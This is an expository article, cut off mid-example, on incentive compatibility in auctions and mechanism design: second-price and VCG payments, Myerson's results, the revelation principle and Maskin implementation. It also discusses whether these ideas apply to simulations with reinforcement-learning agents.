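# Incentive compatibility in auctions, and why it does not carry over to simulations with learning agents

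## What incentive compatibility means, and the claim that it does not apply to learning agents

Rules by which several parties reach a joint outcome are incentive compatible when each party does best by truthfully reporting its private information. The concept comes from economics, where the sealed-bid auction is the usual example.

Suppose a seller offers one painting to three bidders. It is worth €10,000 to the first bidder, €7,000 to the second and €4,000 to the third, and each knows only their own valuation. Each submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder gets the painting. How much each bidder should bid depends on what the winner has to pay.

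Under a pay-your-bid rule, or first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid. If the first bidder bids its true valuation of 10, it gains nothing even if it wins. Against honest rivals, a bid of 8 still wins and leaves a gain of 2, and a bid just over 7 leaves almost 3. This last amount is the bidder's misreport gain, the most it could add to its payoff by misreporting its valuation. But the bidder does not know what its rivals will bid, and a bid of 6 would lose to the bid of 7. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020) explains this trade-off. A lower bid reduces both the price paid after a win and the chance of winning, so the best bid depends on how the others bid. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the standard solution for bidders whose valuations are drawn independently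 from a uniform distribution starting at zero. Each of $n$ bidders bids $(n-1)/n$ of its valuation. With three bidders, each bids two thirds of its valuation, so the bids are roughly 6.67, 4.67 and 2.67. The bidder who values the painting most still wins, but all three bid less than their true valuations.

Under a second-price rule, the highest bidder still wins but pays the second-highest bid. If all three bidders bid their valuations, the first pays 7 and gains 3. Bidding 8 would leave the price at 7, and bidding 6 would lose the painting, so the first bidder gains nothing by understating its valuation. The economist William Vickrey proved in 1961 that a bidder in such an auction can never do better than to bid its valuation, whatever the others bid.

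### Mechanisms and truthful reports

Both auctions are mechanisms, which are published rules that turn participants' messages or actions into an outcome and payments. A participant's private valuation, which economists also call its type, is how much an outcome is worth to that participant, and only that participant knows it. A transfer is a payment to or from a participant. It is measured in the same unit as the valuation, so a participant who values a painting at 10 and buys it for 7 gains 3.

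The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) traces the field to Leonid Hurwicz, who in 1960 described a mechanism as a system in which participants send messages and a fixed rule assigns an outcome to every collection of messages. He added incentive compatibility in 1972.

In symbols, suppose a participant of type $\theta$ reports $r$ while the others report $z$. The mechanism picks the outcome $f(r,z)$ and charges the participant $t(r,z)$, so its payoff is

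$$u(f(r,z),\theta) - t(r,z).$$

The report $r$ affects the outcome and the payment, while the true type $\theta$ affects only how much the outcome is worth to the bidder. The designer chooses $f$ and $t$ and takes $\theta$ as given.

A mechanism is dominant-strategy incentive compatible, or truthful for short, when reporting $r=\theta$ is at least as good as any other report, whatever the others do:

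$$u(f(\theta,z),\theta) - t(\theta,z) \;\ge\; u(f(r,z),\theta) - t(r,z) \quad \text{for all } \theta, r, z.$$

The second-price auction meets this standard. A weaker standard, Bayesian incentive compatibility, requires only that truthful reporting be best on average, given that the others report truthfully and that their types follow a known distribution.

A small change to the pay-your-bid sale separates the two standards. Let the seller ask for valuations, give the painting to the highest, and charge the winner two thirds of the figure it reported. The rule now does the bidders' understating for them. Suppose valuations are uniform between 0 and 12. A bidder with valuation $v$ who reports $r$ beats two honest rivals with probability $(r/12)^2$, and its average payoff is

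$$\left(v - \tfrac{2}{3}r\right)\left(\tfrac{r}{12}\right)^2,$$

which is largest at $r=v$. For the bidder with valuation 10, reporting 8 yields about 2.07 on average, reporting 10 yields 2.31 and reporting 12 yields 2.00. So the rule is Bayesian incentive compatible. It is not truthful in the dominant-strategy sense. If that bidder somehow learned that its rivals had reported 7 and 4, it would report a shade over 7, pay about 4.67 instead of 6.67, and gain 2 more. The weaker standard depends on what participants know and believe about one another.

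Building the participants' own strategies into the rule works far beyond auctions. Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), sets out the general result, known as the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any institution, there is an equivalent incentive-compatible plan in which participants report honestly to a trustworthy mediator. An equilibrium here is a set of strategies in which no participant can gain by changing only their own. Economists give truthful reports so much attention because a designer looking for the best possible rules can search only among the truthful ones without missing anything that equilibrium behaviour could achieve.

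### Agents that learn from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called a reward. The rule that produces this number is the reward function, which is written by a programmer rather than chosen by the agent. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions from what it observes. Training aims to increase the reward by adjusting the policy so that actions that led to high reward become more likely.

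Researchers often put several such agents into one simulated world, each with its own reward function and policy. Each agent's reward then depends on what the others do, and the others are also changing their behaviour. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a small game called Escape Room to show what can go wrong. An agent earns 10 by leaving through a door, but the door works only if enough other agents pull a lever, and each agent that pulls it loses 1. With five agents and two needed at the lever, three can leave for 10 each while two lose 1 each, so the group can collect 28 in total. But an agent that considers only its own reward has no reason to pull the lever.

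This is where an incentive designer comes in. The term means a central planner, possibly itself a learning program, that adds to or taxes agents' rewards to serve a social goal. In Escape Room the planner may add an amount between 0 and 2 to an agent's reward, and anything above 1 makes pulling the lever worthwhile. In the notation of Yang and colleagues, each agent $i$ has a reward

$$R^i(s, \mathbf{a}, u),$$

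where $s$ is the state of the world, $\mathbf{a}$ the actions of all the agents and $u$ the incentive, for instance a payment or a set of tax rates. The planner has a function of its own that produces $u$ from the state and the actions, and it adjusts that function as the agents learn.

The planner can be simpler than this. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) simulates a single agent whose activity causes pollution that builds up over time and harms another party, the principal. The agent learns by Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action will bring in each situation. With only its own reward to learn from, the agent settles into behaviour that is bad for the two parties together. A flat subsidy, set to cover the agent's cost of polluting less and based on nothing else, improves the result.

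### The claim and its three reasons

Yang and colleagues set out to build a planner that learns good incentives, and they address incentive compatibility in one sentence of their introduction. They grant that it is central to auctions but write that it does "not pertain in general to complex simulations involving RL agents", where RL stands for reinforcement learning.

One reason is that the idea of a private preference "may not make sense in the application". The example given is a social dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by acting selfishly but all of them lose if they all do so. Every party in it knows everyone's payoffs, which game theorists call complete information. In Escape Room, for instance, if everybody knows that the door gives a reward of 10 and the lever a penalty of 1, nobody has a secret value as the bidders for the painting did.

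The valuation of 10 in the auction existed before the seller chose any rules, and it stayed at 10 under both of them. A learning agent's preference may also lack this independence from the rules. Yang and colleagues argue that the agent's reward function represents its preference completely, and the incentive is one of that function's inputs. When the planner raises the payment for pulling the lever from 0.5 to 1.5, the same action goes from a loss of 0.5 to a gain of 0.5. Because the planner revises its incentives throughout training, the agent's preference keeps changing, and there may be, in their words, "no a priori or fixed private valuations" to report.

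The remaining reason is that the simulations have a different purpose. Both definitions of incentive compatibility concern a participant's best choices, and the Bayesian one explicitly describes an equilibrium. Yang and colleagues run their simulations "to investigate dynamical behavior rather than to converge to equilibria". They place their work in the tradition of complexity economics, which gives up models that can be solved with pen and paper for richer and more realistic ones. In one simulation, they study how work, trade and income shift as agents gather materials, build houses and trade while a planner changes the tax rates.

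The phrases "in general", "may not make sense" and "may be no" leave room for exceptions. What the agents stand for also matters, and Yang and colleagues have two cases in mind. In the first, set in the future, firms and other self-interested parties each train an AI system and release it into a shared market. In the second, researchers study people, firms or states by using reward-seeking programs as rough models of how they behave when their rationality is limited.

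### Honesty and obedience

Economists use "incentive compatibility" for two different requirements, and the claim about learning agents concerns only one of them. Myerson separates the two by imagining a mediator who collects everyone's private information and then recommends an action to each person. The honesty constraint requires that no participant gain by misreporting what they know. The obedience constraint requires that no participant gain by departing from the recommended action. The older names for the underlying problems are adverse selection (hidden information) and moral hazard (hidden actions). A plan is incentive compatible in Myerson's full sense when honesty and obedience together form an equilibrium.

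Myerson shows the honesty constraint failing in a bargain between one seller and one buyer. The object is worth either 0 or 80 to the seller and either 20 or 100 to the buyer, with even odds in each case. A mediator asks both for their values, recommends a sale whenever the buyer's is higher, and sets the price halfway between them. If the object is worth 0 to the seller and the buyer is honest, a truthful seller gets a price of 10 or 50, for an average profit of 30. A seller who instead claims a value of 80 gets a price of 90 half the time and makes no sale otherwise, which raises the average profit to 45.

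The mediator can remove the incentive to lie by changing the plan. When exactly one side is eager to trade (a seller at 0 or a buyer at 100), the new plan gives that side a profit of only 20 if the sale happens, and the sale happens with probability 5/6. The eager seller now earns 33.33 on average whether they lie or tell the truth, so they have no incentive to lie. But in one case out of twelve, a sale that would have benefited both sides doesn't happen.

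In practice, obedience is quite a different problem from honesty, though the two often occur together. *A Perspective on Incentive Design* (Ratliff, Dong and colleagues, 2018), the survey that Yang and colleagues cite on auctions, describes an electricity company that pays households to use less power at peak times. The company does not know what each household needs, such as whether someone works from home or has a medical condition that calls for more heating, so it has to satisfy an honesty constraint to get households to choose the payment plan meant for them. It also does not know how much a household has cut back, because the meter shows what the household used, not what it would have used otherwise. The company therefore has to satisfy an obedience constraint to get the household to make the effort. The survey formally states both conditions and calls both incentive compatibility.

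Incentive compatibility also has two meanings in writing on learning agents. Garrido-Merchán's monograph, which pairs terms from game theory with terms from reinforcement learning, translates it as "reward hacking does not pay". Reward hacking means scoring well in a way the designer did not intend, which an agent can do without reporting anything.

Yang and colleagues are referring to the honesty constraint when they describe the aim of incentive compatibility in auctions as eliciting "truthful reporting of private valuations". If every party knows the payoffs, there may be nothing to report, and if the incentive keeps changing an agent's reward, there may be no settled truth to compare a report with. Their point that simulations serve to study changing behaviour, not to reach equilibria, is not specifically about reports. The obedience constraint still applies in their own example, Escape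 Room, where an agent that loses 1 by pulling the lever will learn to pull it only if the planner adds more than 1 to its reward.

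## How an auction makes the truth the best report

In the sale of a single object, the second-price rule satisfies the honesty constraint. Let $v$ be a bidder's valuation and $p$ the highest bid among its rivals. If the bidder wins, it pays $p$ and gains $v-p$. If it loses, it gains nothing. Its own bid determines only whether it wins and does not change either amount.

If $p$ is below $v$, every bid above $p$, including the true bid, wins at price $p$. A bid below $p$ gives up a gain of $v-p$. If $p$ is above $v$, the true bid loses, which is the best available result because winning would cost the bidder more than the object is worth to it. If $p$ equals $v$, winning and losing both leave the bidder with zero. No other bid beats $v$ in any of these cases, so the bidder does not need to know which one applies.

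Vickrey pointed out in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961) that this also saves bidders effort. Under a pay-your-bid rule, they have to study the market and guess at one another's strategies. Under a second-price rule, each bidder only has to work out what the object is worth to it, "at a considerable saving in mental strain". The truth is the best bid only if the winner pays exactly the bid it had to beat. A third-price rule, which Vickrey also considered, charges the winner less than that and so gives bidders a reason to overstate. In the painting sale, where the valuations are 10, 7 and 4, the bidder with the valuation of 7 could bid 11, win, and pay only 4.

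Economists call truthful bidding weakly dominant here, meaning it is never worse than any other bid and is better against some rival bids. The dominance is only weak because many other bids often earn just as much. In the painting sale, the first bidder gains 3 whether it bids 7.01, 10 or 1,000. The third bidder, whose valuation is 4, gains nothing from any bid below 10.

The advantage of bidding truthfully shows only over many sales against different rivals. A bidder with valuation 10 who bids 8 does worse than with a bid of 10 only when the highest rival bid lies between 8 and 10. Against two rivals who bid truthfully and have valuations uniform between 0 and 12, that happens in one sale out of four, and the bidder's average gain drops from 2.31 to 2.07. A participant that judges bids only by their results therefore gets rather weak evidence that the true bid is best, and some learning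 algorithms settle on other bids.

### Several objects at once

The same idea works for sales of many objects, and for any other choice among outcomes that participants value differently. Economists call the general version the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, after Vickrey and Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, who extended his work in the early 1970s. Each participant reports how much it values every outcome, and the mechanism picks the outcome with the highest total reported value. It then charges each participant the amount by which its presence reduces the total for the others.

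In symbols, let $r_j(o)$ be the valuation that participant $j$ reports for outcome $o$, and let $o^*$ be the outcome with the highest reported total. Participant $i$ pays

$$t_i = \max_{o}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j(o) \;-\; \sum_{j\neq i} r_j(o^*).$$

The first term is the most the others could have had without $i$, and the second is what they get with $i$ present.

Suppose a seller offers two objects, A and B. Bidder 1 values the pair at 10 and either object alone at nothing. Bidder 2 wants only A and values it at 6, and bidder 3 wants only B and values it at 7. Selling to bidders 2 and 3 gives a total value of 13, compared with 10 for selling to bidder 1, so bidders 2 and 3 win.

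| Bidder | Best total for the others without it | The others' total in the chosen outcome | Payment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

Without bidder 3, the objects would go to bidder 1, for a total value of 10. With bidder 3 present, the others get only 6, the value of A to bidder 2, so bidder 3 pays the difference of 4. With a single object for sale, the same formula gives the second-price rule. The winner pays the second-highest valuation, because the bidder with that valuation would otherwise get the object. Losers pay nothing, since their presence doesn't change what the others get.

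To see why nobody gains by misreporting, write out the payoff of a participant whose true valuation is $v_i$:

$$v_i(o^*) - t_i = \Big[\,v_i(o^*) + \sum_{j\neq i} r_j(o^*)\Big] \;-\; \max_{o}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j(o).$$

The last term does not depend on $i$'s report, so $i$ can ignore it. The bracket is the group's total valuation, with $i$'s part counted at its true value. The mechanism chooses the outcome that maximizes the sum of the reports. If $i$ reports truthfully, that sum equals the bracket, so no other report can make the bracket larger. Nisan (2014), in *Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, describes this as aligning each participant's interest with total welfare. An honest participant also never makes a loss, because its payoff is the best total with it present minus the best total without it.

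Inducing honest reports may cost the organiser money. In the example the seller collects 7, although bidder 1 was willing to pay up to 10 for the two objects. The problem is worse for a public agency Vickrey designed, which buys a commodity from every seller and resells it to every buyer. To make honest reports of supply and demand the best ones, the agency has to pay sellers more on average than the competitive price and charge buyers less, so it runs a loss. Vickrey found that changes that reduced the loss either brought back the incentive to misreport or required the agency to know the right price already.

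The guarantee also covers only participants who act alone. If bidder 2 reports 10 for A instead of 6, its own payment stays at 3, but bidder 3's payment falls from 4 to zero. If bidders 2 and 3 both report 10, neither pays anything. Each loses nothing by exaggerating and lowers the other's payment. Vickrey noticed a similar common interest among the sellers in his agency scheme, and he assumed there was no collusion when he proved his result for the second-price auction.

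### When a valuation is a single number

VCG always picks the outcome with the highest total valuation, but a seller may want something else, such as more revenue. In *Optimal Auction Design*, Myerson (1981) worked out which other ways of choosing a winner are compatible with honest reports when each bidder's valuation is a single number. He used Bayesian incentive compatibility, which requires honesty to be best on average.

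Let $Q(r)$ be the chance that a report of $r$ wins, averaged over the honest reports of the others, and let $T(r)$ be the average payment. An honest bidder with valuation $v$ expects to gain $U(v) = vQ(v) - T(v)$. If it reports $s$ instead, it expects $vQ(s) - T(s)$, which equals $U(s) + (v-s)Q(s)$. Honesty requires that this be no more than $U(v)$. The same must hold for a bidder with valuation $s$ who thinks of reporting $v$. Taken together, for $v$ greater than $s$, the two requirements give

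$$(v-s)\,Q(s) \;\le\; U(v)-U(s) \;\le\; (v-s)\,Q(v).$$

So $Q(s)$ cannot exceed $Q(v)$. The chance of winning must rise with the report, or at least never fall. Letting $s$ approach $v$ shows that the gain $U$ grows at the rate $Q$, and therefore

$$U(v) = U(0) + \int_0^v Q(s)\,ds, \qquad T(v) = vQ(v) - \int_0^v Q(s)\,ds - U(0).$$

The rule for choosing the winner determines the average payments, apart from the constant $U(0)$, the gain of a bidder with the lowest possible valuation, which is zero here. Myerson also proved the converse, that if a bidder's chance of winning never falls as their report rises, these payments make honest reporting the best policy on average.

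The formula explains why an honest bidder with valuation 10 gains 2.31 on average both in the second-price auction and in the sale where the winner pays two thirds of its reported valuation. In both auctions the highest of three reports wins, so $Q(s) = (s/12)^2$, and its integral from 0 to 10 is 2.31. The two rules differ only in what happens in individual sales.

An auction is dominant-strategy incentive compatible if truthful reporting is each bidder's best choice whatever its rivals report. For any fixed set of rival reports, a bidder then wins if it bids above some threshold and loses if it bids below it. If losers pay nothing, a winner must pay exactly its threshold, which in a second-price auction is the highest rival bid.

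*Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (Nisan and Ronen, 2007) gives an example in which the condition fails. A seller awards an object to the second-highest bidder at the third-highest price. Alice values it at $2 million, Bob at $1.7 million and Carol at $1 million. If all three bid honestly, Bob wins and pays $1 million. Alice would therefore like to bid a little less than Bob, after which Bob would like to bid less than Alice, and so on, so nobody has a dominant strategy. Changing the price would not help, because a higher bid can turn a win into a loss, which violates Myerson's condition.

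### From any equilibrium to honest reports

The revelation principle allows a designer to search only among incentive-compatible mechanisms. To prove it, take any auction and an equilibrium in which a bidder of type $\theta$ uses the strategy $\sigma(\theta)$. Build a second mechanism that asks the bidders for their types and applies the original rules to the strategies that those types would have used. If everyone is honest, the outcome is the same as in the original auction. Suppose that a bidder of type $\theta$ could gain by reporting $\theta'$. The new mechanism would then use $\sigma(\theta')$ for that bidder, who could therefore have gained in the original auction by playing $\sigma(\theta')$. Myerson remarks that such a bidder would have been "lying to himself" in the original auction. But nobody can gain in an equilibrium by changing only their own strategy, so honest reporting is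 an equilibrium of the new mechanism. If the original strategies are dominant, the same argument makes honesty dominant in the new mechanism.

The revelation principle moves the strategic calculation from the bidders to the mechanism. To turn a pay-your-bid auction into one where truthful bidding is best, the seller has to know how far below their valuations bidders would have bid. The figure of two thirds, for instance, depends on the number of bidders and the distribution of their valuations. The proof also assumes that bidders in the original auction play an equilibrium, so it doesn't apply if they don't.

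### Choices without payments

All the mechanisms so far use transfers, and truthful reporting is much harder to obtain without them. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved this independently, in results that *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) dates to 1973–1975. Their theorem covers rules that use the participants' rankings, and no chance, to pick one of at least three options. Participants may submit any ranking, and every option can win under some set of rankings. If honesty is a dominant strategy for everyone, the rule must be a dictatorship, in which the outcome is always the same participant's favourite.

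In an ordinary vote, people can gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose nine committee members choose among three sites, and the site with the most first choices wins. Four members put North first, three put East first and two put South first, so North wins. But if the two who want South prefer East to North, they can name East as their favourite, and East wins by five votes to four without their paying anything for the misreport.

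Truthful rules do exist where the theorem's conditions do not hold. With only two options, majority voting is truthful. There are also truthful rules when the options lie on a line and everybody likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Suppose three colleagues want an office at 18, 20 and 23 degrees, and the rule picks the middle report. If the one who wants 23 reports 30, the office stays at 20.

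Payments loosen the limit but do not remove it. Curry, Fan and colleagues describe Kevin Roberts's 1979 theorem in *Automated Mechanism Design* (2025). If there are three or more outcomes and participants may value them in any way, the only truthful mechanisms are VCG and its weighted variants, which can give some participants' reports more weight and favour some outcomes over others. Curry and colleagues add that most auctions do not meet this condition, which would require, for example, that a bidder could place any positive or negative value on what its rivals receive. Still, few other general methods are known, so it matters a good deal whether VCG is practical.

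### When the best outcome is too hard to find

VCG requires the outcome with the highest total, not just a good approximation, and finding that outcome can be very hard. With 40 bids for various bundles of objects, there are about a trillion sets of bids that the seller might accept. Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham (2002), in *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions*, show that the problem is NP-hard even if each bidder wants only one bundle. No known algorithm solves it quickly in every case, so sellers with many objects use shortcuts.

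One shortcut accepts the highest bid first, then the next highest that does not conflict with it, and so on. In the example with objects A and B, it accepts bidder 1's bid of 10, which leaves nothing to sell, so the total is 10 instead of 13. Suppose the seller still calculates payments by the VCG formula, using the shortcut wherever the formula requires the best outcome. If bidder 3 reports its true valuation of 7, it gets nothing and pays nothing. If it reports 11, the shortcut accepts its bid first, rejects bidder 1 and sells A to bidder 2. The others now have 6, when they would have had 10 without bidder 3. Bidder 3 therefore pays 4 for an object it values at 7, and its misreport gain is 3.

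The shortcut's error was also 3. Nisan and Ronen prove that VCG payments tie a participant's payoff to the total valuation, whichever algorithm picks the outcome. This total uses the participant's true valuation and the others' reported ones. A misreport therefore raises the participant's payoff only if it leads the algorithm to an outcome with a higher total, and the payoff rises by the same amount as the total. Bidder 3's lie corrects the seller's mistake, so bidder 3's gain equals the shortcut's error.

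However, bidder 3 has to know when to lie. If bidder 1 valued the pair at 14, the right decision would be to sell it to bidder 1. Bidder 3 could still win B by reporting 15, but it would pay $14-6=8$ and lose 1. So bidder 3 again has to guess what its rivals will bid, as in a pay-your-bid auction.

An honest bidder can even lose money. Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham consider a shortcut that ranks bids by price per object. Red bids 10 for A, Green bids 19 for A and B together, and Blue bids 8 for B. The prices per object are 10, 9.5 and 8, so Red and Blue win with a total of 18, although Green alone offers 19. Under the VCG formula, Red then pays $19-8=11$ for an object that it values at 10, so it would have done better to bid 9 and lose the auction.

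Rounding can cause the same problem. In an example of Nisan's, two bidders compete for two identical objects, and each values one object at 1.9 and both at 3.1. The best outcome gives each bidder one object, for a total value of 3.8. An algorithm that first rounds the valuations down to 1 and 3 gives both objects to one bidder, who pays 3.1 and gains nothing. If this bidder instead claims to value a single object at 3, it gets one object for 1.2 and gains 0.7.

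Nisan and Ronen show that a cleverer shortcut will not solve the problem. For auctions of several different objects, they prove that if a mechanism with VCG payments is truthful but does not always find the best outcome, it must sometimes withhold an object from the only bidder who wants it. For example, selling everything as one bundle is truthful, since it amounts to a second-price auction for the bundle, and it needs almost no computation. But if bidder 1 stays away, bidder 3 wins the bundle and A goes unused, although bidder 2 would have paid up to 6 for it. For identical objects, Dobzinski and Nisan (2006), in *Approximations by Computationally-Efficient VCG-Based Mechanisms*, found that fast mechanisms with VCG payments can guarantee only half of the best total, while fast algorithms that ignore incentives can get as close to the best total as one likes.

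Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham show that a different payment rule can restore honest reporting. They keep the shortcut but charge each winner the lowest bid with which it would still have won. Raising a bid never makes it lose under the shortcut, so Myerson's condition holds, and charging this price makes honest reporting best. With the highest-bid-first shortcut, bidder 3 would have to pay 10 for B, which is worth only 7 to it, so it no longer wants to report 11. Bidder 1 wins and pays 7. The reports are honest, but the total value is still 10 rather than 13. The method also relies on each bidder wanting a single bundle. A bidder who wants several can gain by misreporting one bid to help another.

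Lavi and Swamy use lotteries to convert a large class of approximation algorithms into mechanisms in which honesty is best on average over the mechanism's own random draws. Some designers accept a weaker guarantee for better results, as Curry and colleagues report for auctions whose rules a neural network has learned.

Nisan and Ronen's own remedy uses the fact that a misreport helps a participant only by improving the outcome. Each participant may submit an appeal with its valuation, suggesting other figures to try. For example, bidder 3 reports 7 and suggests running the shortcut as if it had reported 11. The mechanism tries both and keeps the outcome with the higher total according to the actual reports. A participant who knows of a profitable lie can then get the same benefit while telling the truth. This is a good reason to be honest, but truth-telling is still not a dominant strategy,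 because a lie that the participant has not thought of might do better.

Shao, Shimizu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful and Trustworthy IoT AI Agents via Immediate-Penalty Enforcement*, propose fines instead. They simulate a market in which learning agents trade electricity on behalf of households under an approximate VCG mechanism, and the operator fines agents for bids it finds too far from their true valuations. The expected fine has to exceed what an agent gains by misreporting. If the gain is 3 and the operator catches half of all misreports, the fine must be more than 6. They estimate the largest possible gain by multiplying the fraction of welfare that the approximation loses by the most that any one household contributes. This estimate may be too low, because Nisan and Ronen's result supports only a larger bound, the same fraction of total welfare. The scheme also needs an operator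 who can compare bids with true valuations, and in an ordinary auction only the bidder knows its valuation.

### What the proofs assume

Besides the absence of collusion, the case for truthful reporting in auctions rests on five assumptions.

- The valuation exists before the mechanism and stays fixed. In the second-price proof, $v$ is the same number whatever anyone bids. Myerson points out that this may fail when bidders are unsure of an object's quality. How much someone enjoys looking at a painting does not depend on the other bidders. But if the painting might be a copy, a bidder who learned that its rivals valued it at very little could honestly lower its own valuation.

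- Payments are separable from the valuation. A participant's payoff is its valuation minus what it pays, and the payment does not change what the object is worth. A spending limit is enough to upset this. A bidder with valuation 10 and only 5 to spend cannot safely bid 10, because it might win at a price of 7.

- The mechanism finds the best outcome exactly, if it uses VCG payments. Otherwise, a participant's misreport gain can be as large as the gap between the best total and the one that the mechanism reaches with honest reports.

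- The designer fixes the rules in advance and keeps to them. Nisan calls this the "power of commitment". A seller who saw a top bid of 10 could slip in a false bid of 9.99 and collect almost the whole valuation, so Vickrey suggested that a trustworthy third party hold the bids until the sale. Repeated sales bring a further difficulty. If the seller uses today's bids to set tomorrow's minimum price, bidders have a reason to bid low today.

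- The participant finds its best report. The proofs identify that report, but they do not show that anyone will submit it. A bidder has to follow the argument, trust someone who has, or discover the right bid by trial and error, and in many sales a wrong bid earns exactly as much.

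## When the payoffs are known to everyone

Yang and colleagues' first reason for setting incentive compatibility aside is that the payoffs in a simulation may be "known to all parties". Agents still have to report their payoffs unless those parties include the designer.

If the designer knows everyone's payoffs and can impose an outcome, there is no problem left to solve. Maskin (2007), in *Mechanism Design*, calls the mechanism for this case "trivial". A government that knows which public works are best passes a law ordering them, and an auctioneer who knows which bidder values an object most gives it to that bidder. In the painting sale, where the valuations are 10, 7 and 4, a seller who knew them could offer the painting to the bidder who values it at 10 for 9.99 and refuse to bargain.

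### When the participants know and the designer does not

Serrano (2003), in *The Theory of Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, gives the example of a house renovation. The owner and the contractor both know how many days the plumber failed to turn up, but a court cannot check. This still counts as complete information, because the term refers only to what the participants know. The designer of the rules may still have to get the facts from them.

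*Implementation Theory* (Maskin and Sjostrom, 2002) describes a planner who, with three or more participants, asks each of them about everybody and disregards a single dissenter when all the others agree. Suppose the three bidders for the painting know one another's valuations and the seller does not. The seller asks each bidder for all three valuations, believes any list that at least two of them submit, and sells to the bidder with the highest valuation on that list, at that valuation. If two bidders submit the true list, the third cannot change the outcome by submitting a different one, so honesty is an equilibrium. The seller collects 10, compared with 7 in a second-price auction. The same argument works for any other goal the seller might have, such as giving the painting to the bidder who values it least.

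Unfortunately, it also works for lies. If all three bidders submit a list in which the painting is worth 1 to the first bidder and nothing to the others, the first bidder gets it for 1, and no single bidder can prevent this. The first bidder gains 9 instead of nothing and the other two lose nothing, so the bidders have a reason to prefer the lie.

Maskin and Sjostrom point out that this is a general weakness of the revelation principle, which guarantees only that honesty is one of the equilibria. Economists who study complete information therefore usually set a higher standard, under which a mechanism implements a goal only if all its equilibria lead to outcomes the designer wants.

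### Ruling out the shared lies

Maskin shows how a designer can meet this standard in a small example. An energy authority has to choose one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob. Alice cares about convenience and Bob about safety, and their rankings of the fuels depend on how much weight they give to the future. Both know whether they are in state 1, where they care more about the present, or state 2, where they care more about the future. The authority does not know the state, but it wants each consumer to get their first or second choice.

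| State | Alice's ranking | Bob's ranking | What the authority wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | gas, oil, coal, nuclear | nuclear, oil, coal, gas | oil |
| 2 | nuclear, gas, coal, oil | oil, gas, coal, nuclear | gas |

Suppose the authority asks Alice and Bob which state it is, and tosses a coin between oil and gas if they disagree. Alice prefers gas to oil in both states, so she always answers "state 2". Bob prefers oil to gas in both states, so he always answers "state 1". The authority therefore tosses the coin every time and chooses correctly only half the time.

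In Maskin's solution, Alice picks a row of the following table and Bob picks a column at the same time. The authority supplies the fuel in the cell where the row and column meet, without asking either of them for the state.

| | Bob picks left | Bob picks right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice picks top | oil | coal |
| Alice picks bottom | nuclear | gas |

In state 1, Bob does better with the left column whichever row Alice picks, because he prefers oil to coal and nuclear to gas. Alice expects this and picks the top row because she prefers oil to nuclear. In state 2, Alice does better with the bottom row whatever Bob does, so Bob picks the right column to get gas instead of nuclear. Each state has only one equilibrium, and it yields the fuel the authority wants.

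Maskin proved in 1977 that no such mechanism exists unless the goal satisfies a condition now called Maskin monotonicity. If the designer wants an outcome in one state, and that outcome does not fall relative to any alternative in anyone's ranking when the state changes, the designer must still want it in the new state. The authority's goal satisfies this condition. Between state 1 and state 2, oil falls below coal and nuclear in Alice's ranking, so the authority is free to drop it.

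In a modified version of the example, state 2 differs from state 1 only in that Alice puts nuclear above coal. The authority wants oil in state 1 and nuclear in state 2. Oil has not fallen in anyone's ranking, so this goal is not monotonic, and no mechanism can achieve it. Any pair of strategies that is an equilibrium in state 1 and leads to oil is also an equilibrium in state 2, where oil is the wrong fuel. Bob's ranking is the same in both states, so he has no new reason to change his strategy. Alice could gain only by getting gas, the one fuel she prefers to oil in either state, and if a change of strategy would get her gas, she would already have made it in state 1.

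Monotonicity matters because it gives a participant a believable way to expose a shared lie. In the original example, suppose Alice and Bob both claim to be in state 1, and the authority offers Alice coal in place of oil. She would accept if they were really in state 2, where she prefers coal, and refuse if the claim were true. *Maskin meets Abreu and Matsushima* (Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues, 2022) calls a participant in Alice's position a "whistle-blower". In the changed example, no offer to either of them would distinguish the truth from the lie.

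With at least three participants, a mechanism exists for any monotonic goal that also satisfies no veto power. This condition requires the designer to want an outcome whenever all participants, or all but one, rank it first. When participants divide goods and each wants more for themselves, no two have the same favourite, so the condition holds. The task is harder with two participants because, when they contradict each other, the designer cannot tell which one has departed from the plan.

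To break up unwanted equilibria, the usual proofs use a contest in which participants name whole numbers and whoever names the highest gets their favourite outcome. Anyone can name a still higher number, so play never settles in the contest. Chen and colleagues do without it when the designer can use lotteries and payments. Their mechanism offers each participant a limited set of reports and makes no payments in equilibrium, and it can achieve a goal exactly when the goal is monotonic.

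### A mechanism in stages

Monotonicity rules out some ordinary goals, such as setting the price equal to the buyer's value. Suppose a good costs the seller nothing and is worth either 10 or 14 to the buyer, and both of them know which. When the value rises from 10 to 14, buying at 10 becomes more attractive to the buyer, and the seller's preferences stay the same. The purchase at 10 has not fallen in anyone's ranking, so monotonicity would require the price to stay at 10.

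Moore and Repullo (1988), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation*, found a way around this by letting participants respond to one another in turn. They showed that, when there is at least one private good, a mechanism with no more than three stages can achieve almost any goal, often with only two participants. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, explain the method with the good worth 14 or 10:

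1. The buyer announces "high" or "low". After "high", the buyer pays 14 and the game ends.
2. After "low", the seller can accept the announcement, in which case the buyer pays 10, or challenge it.
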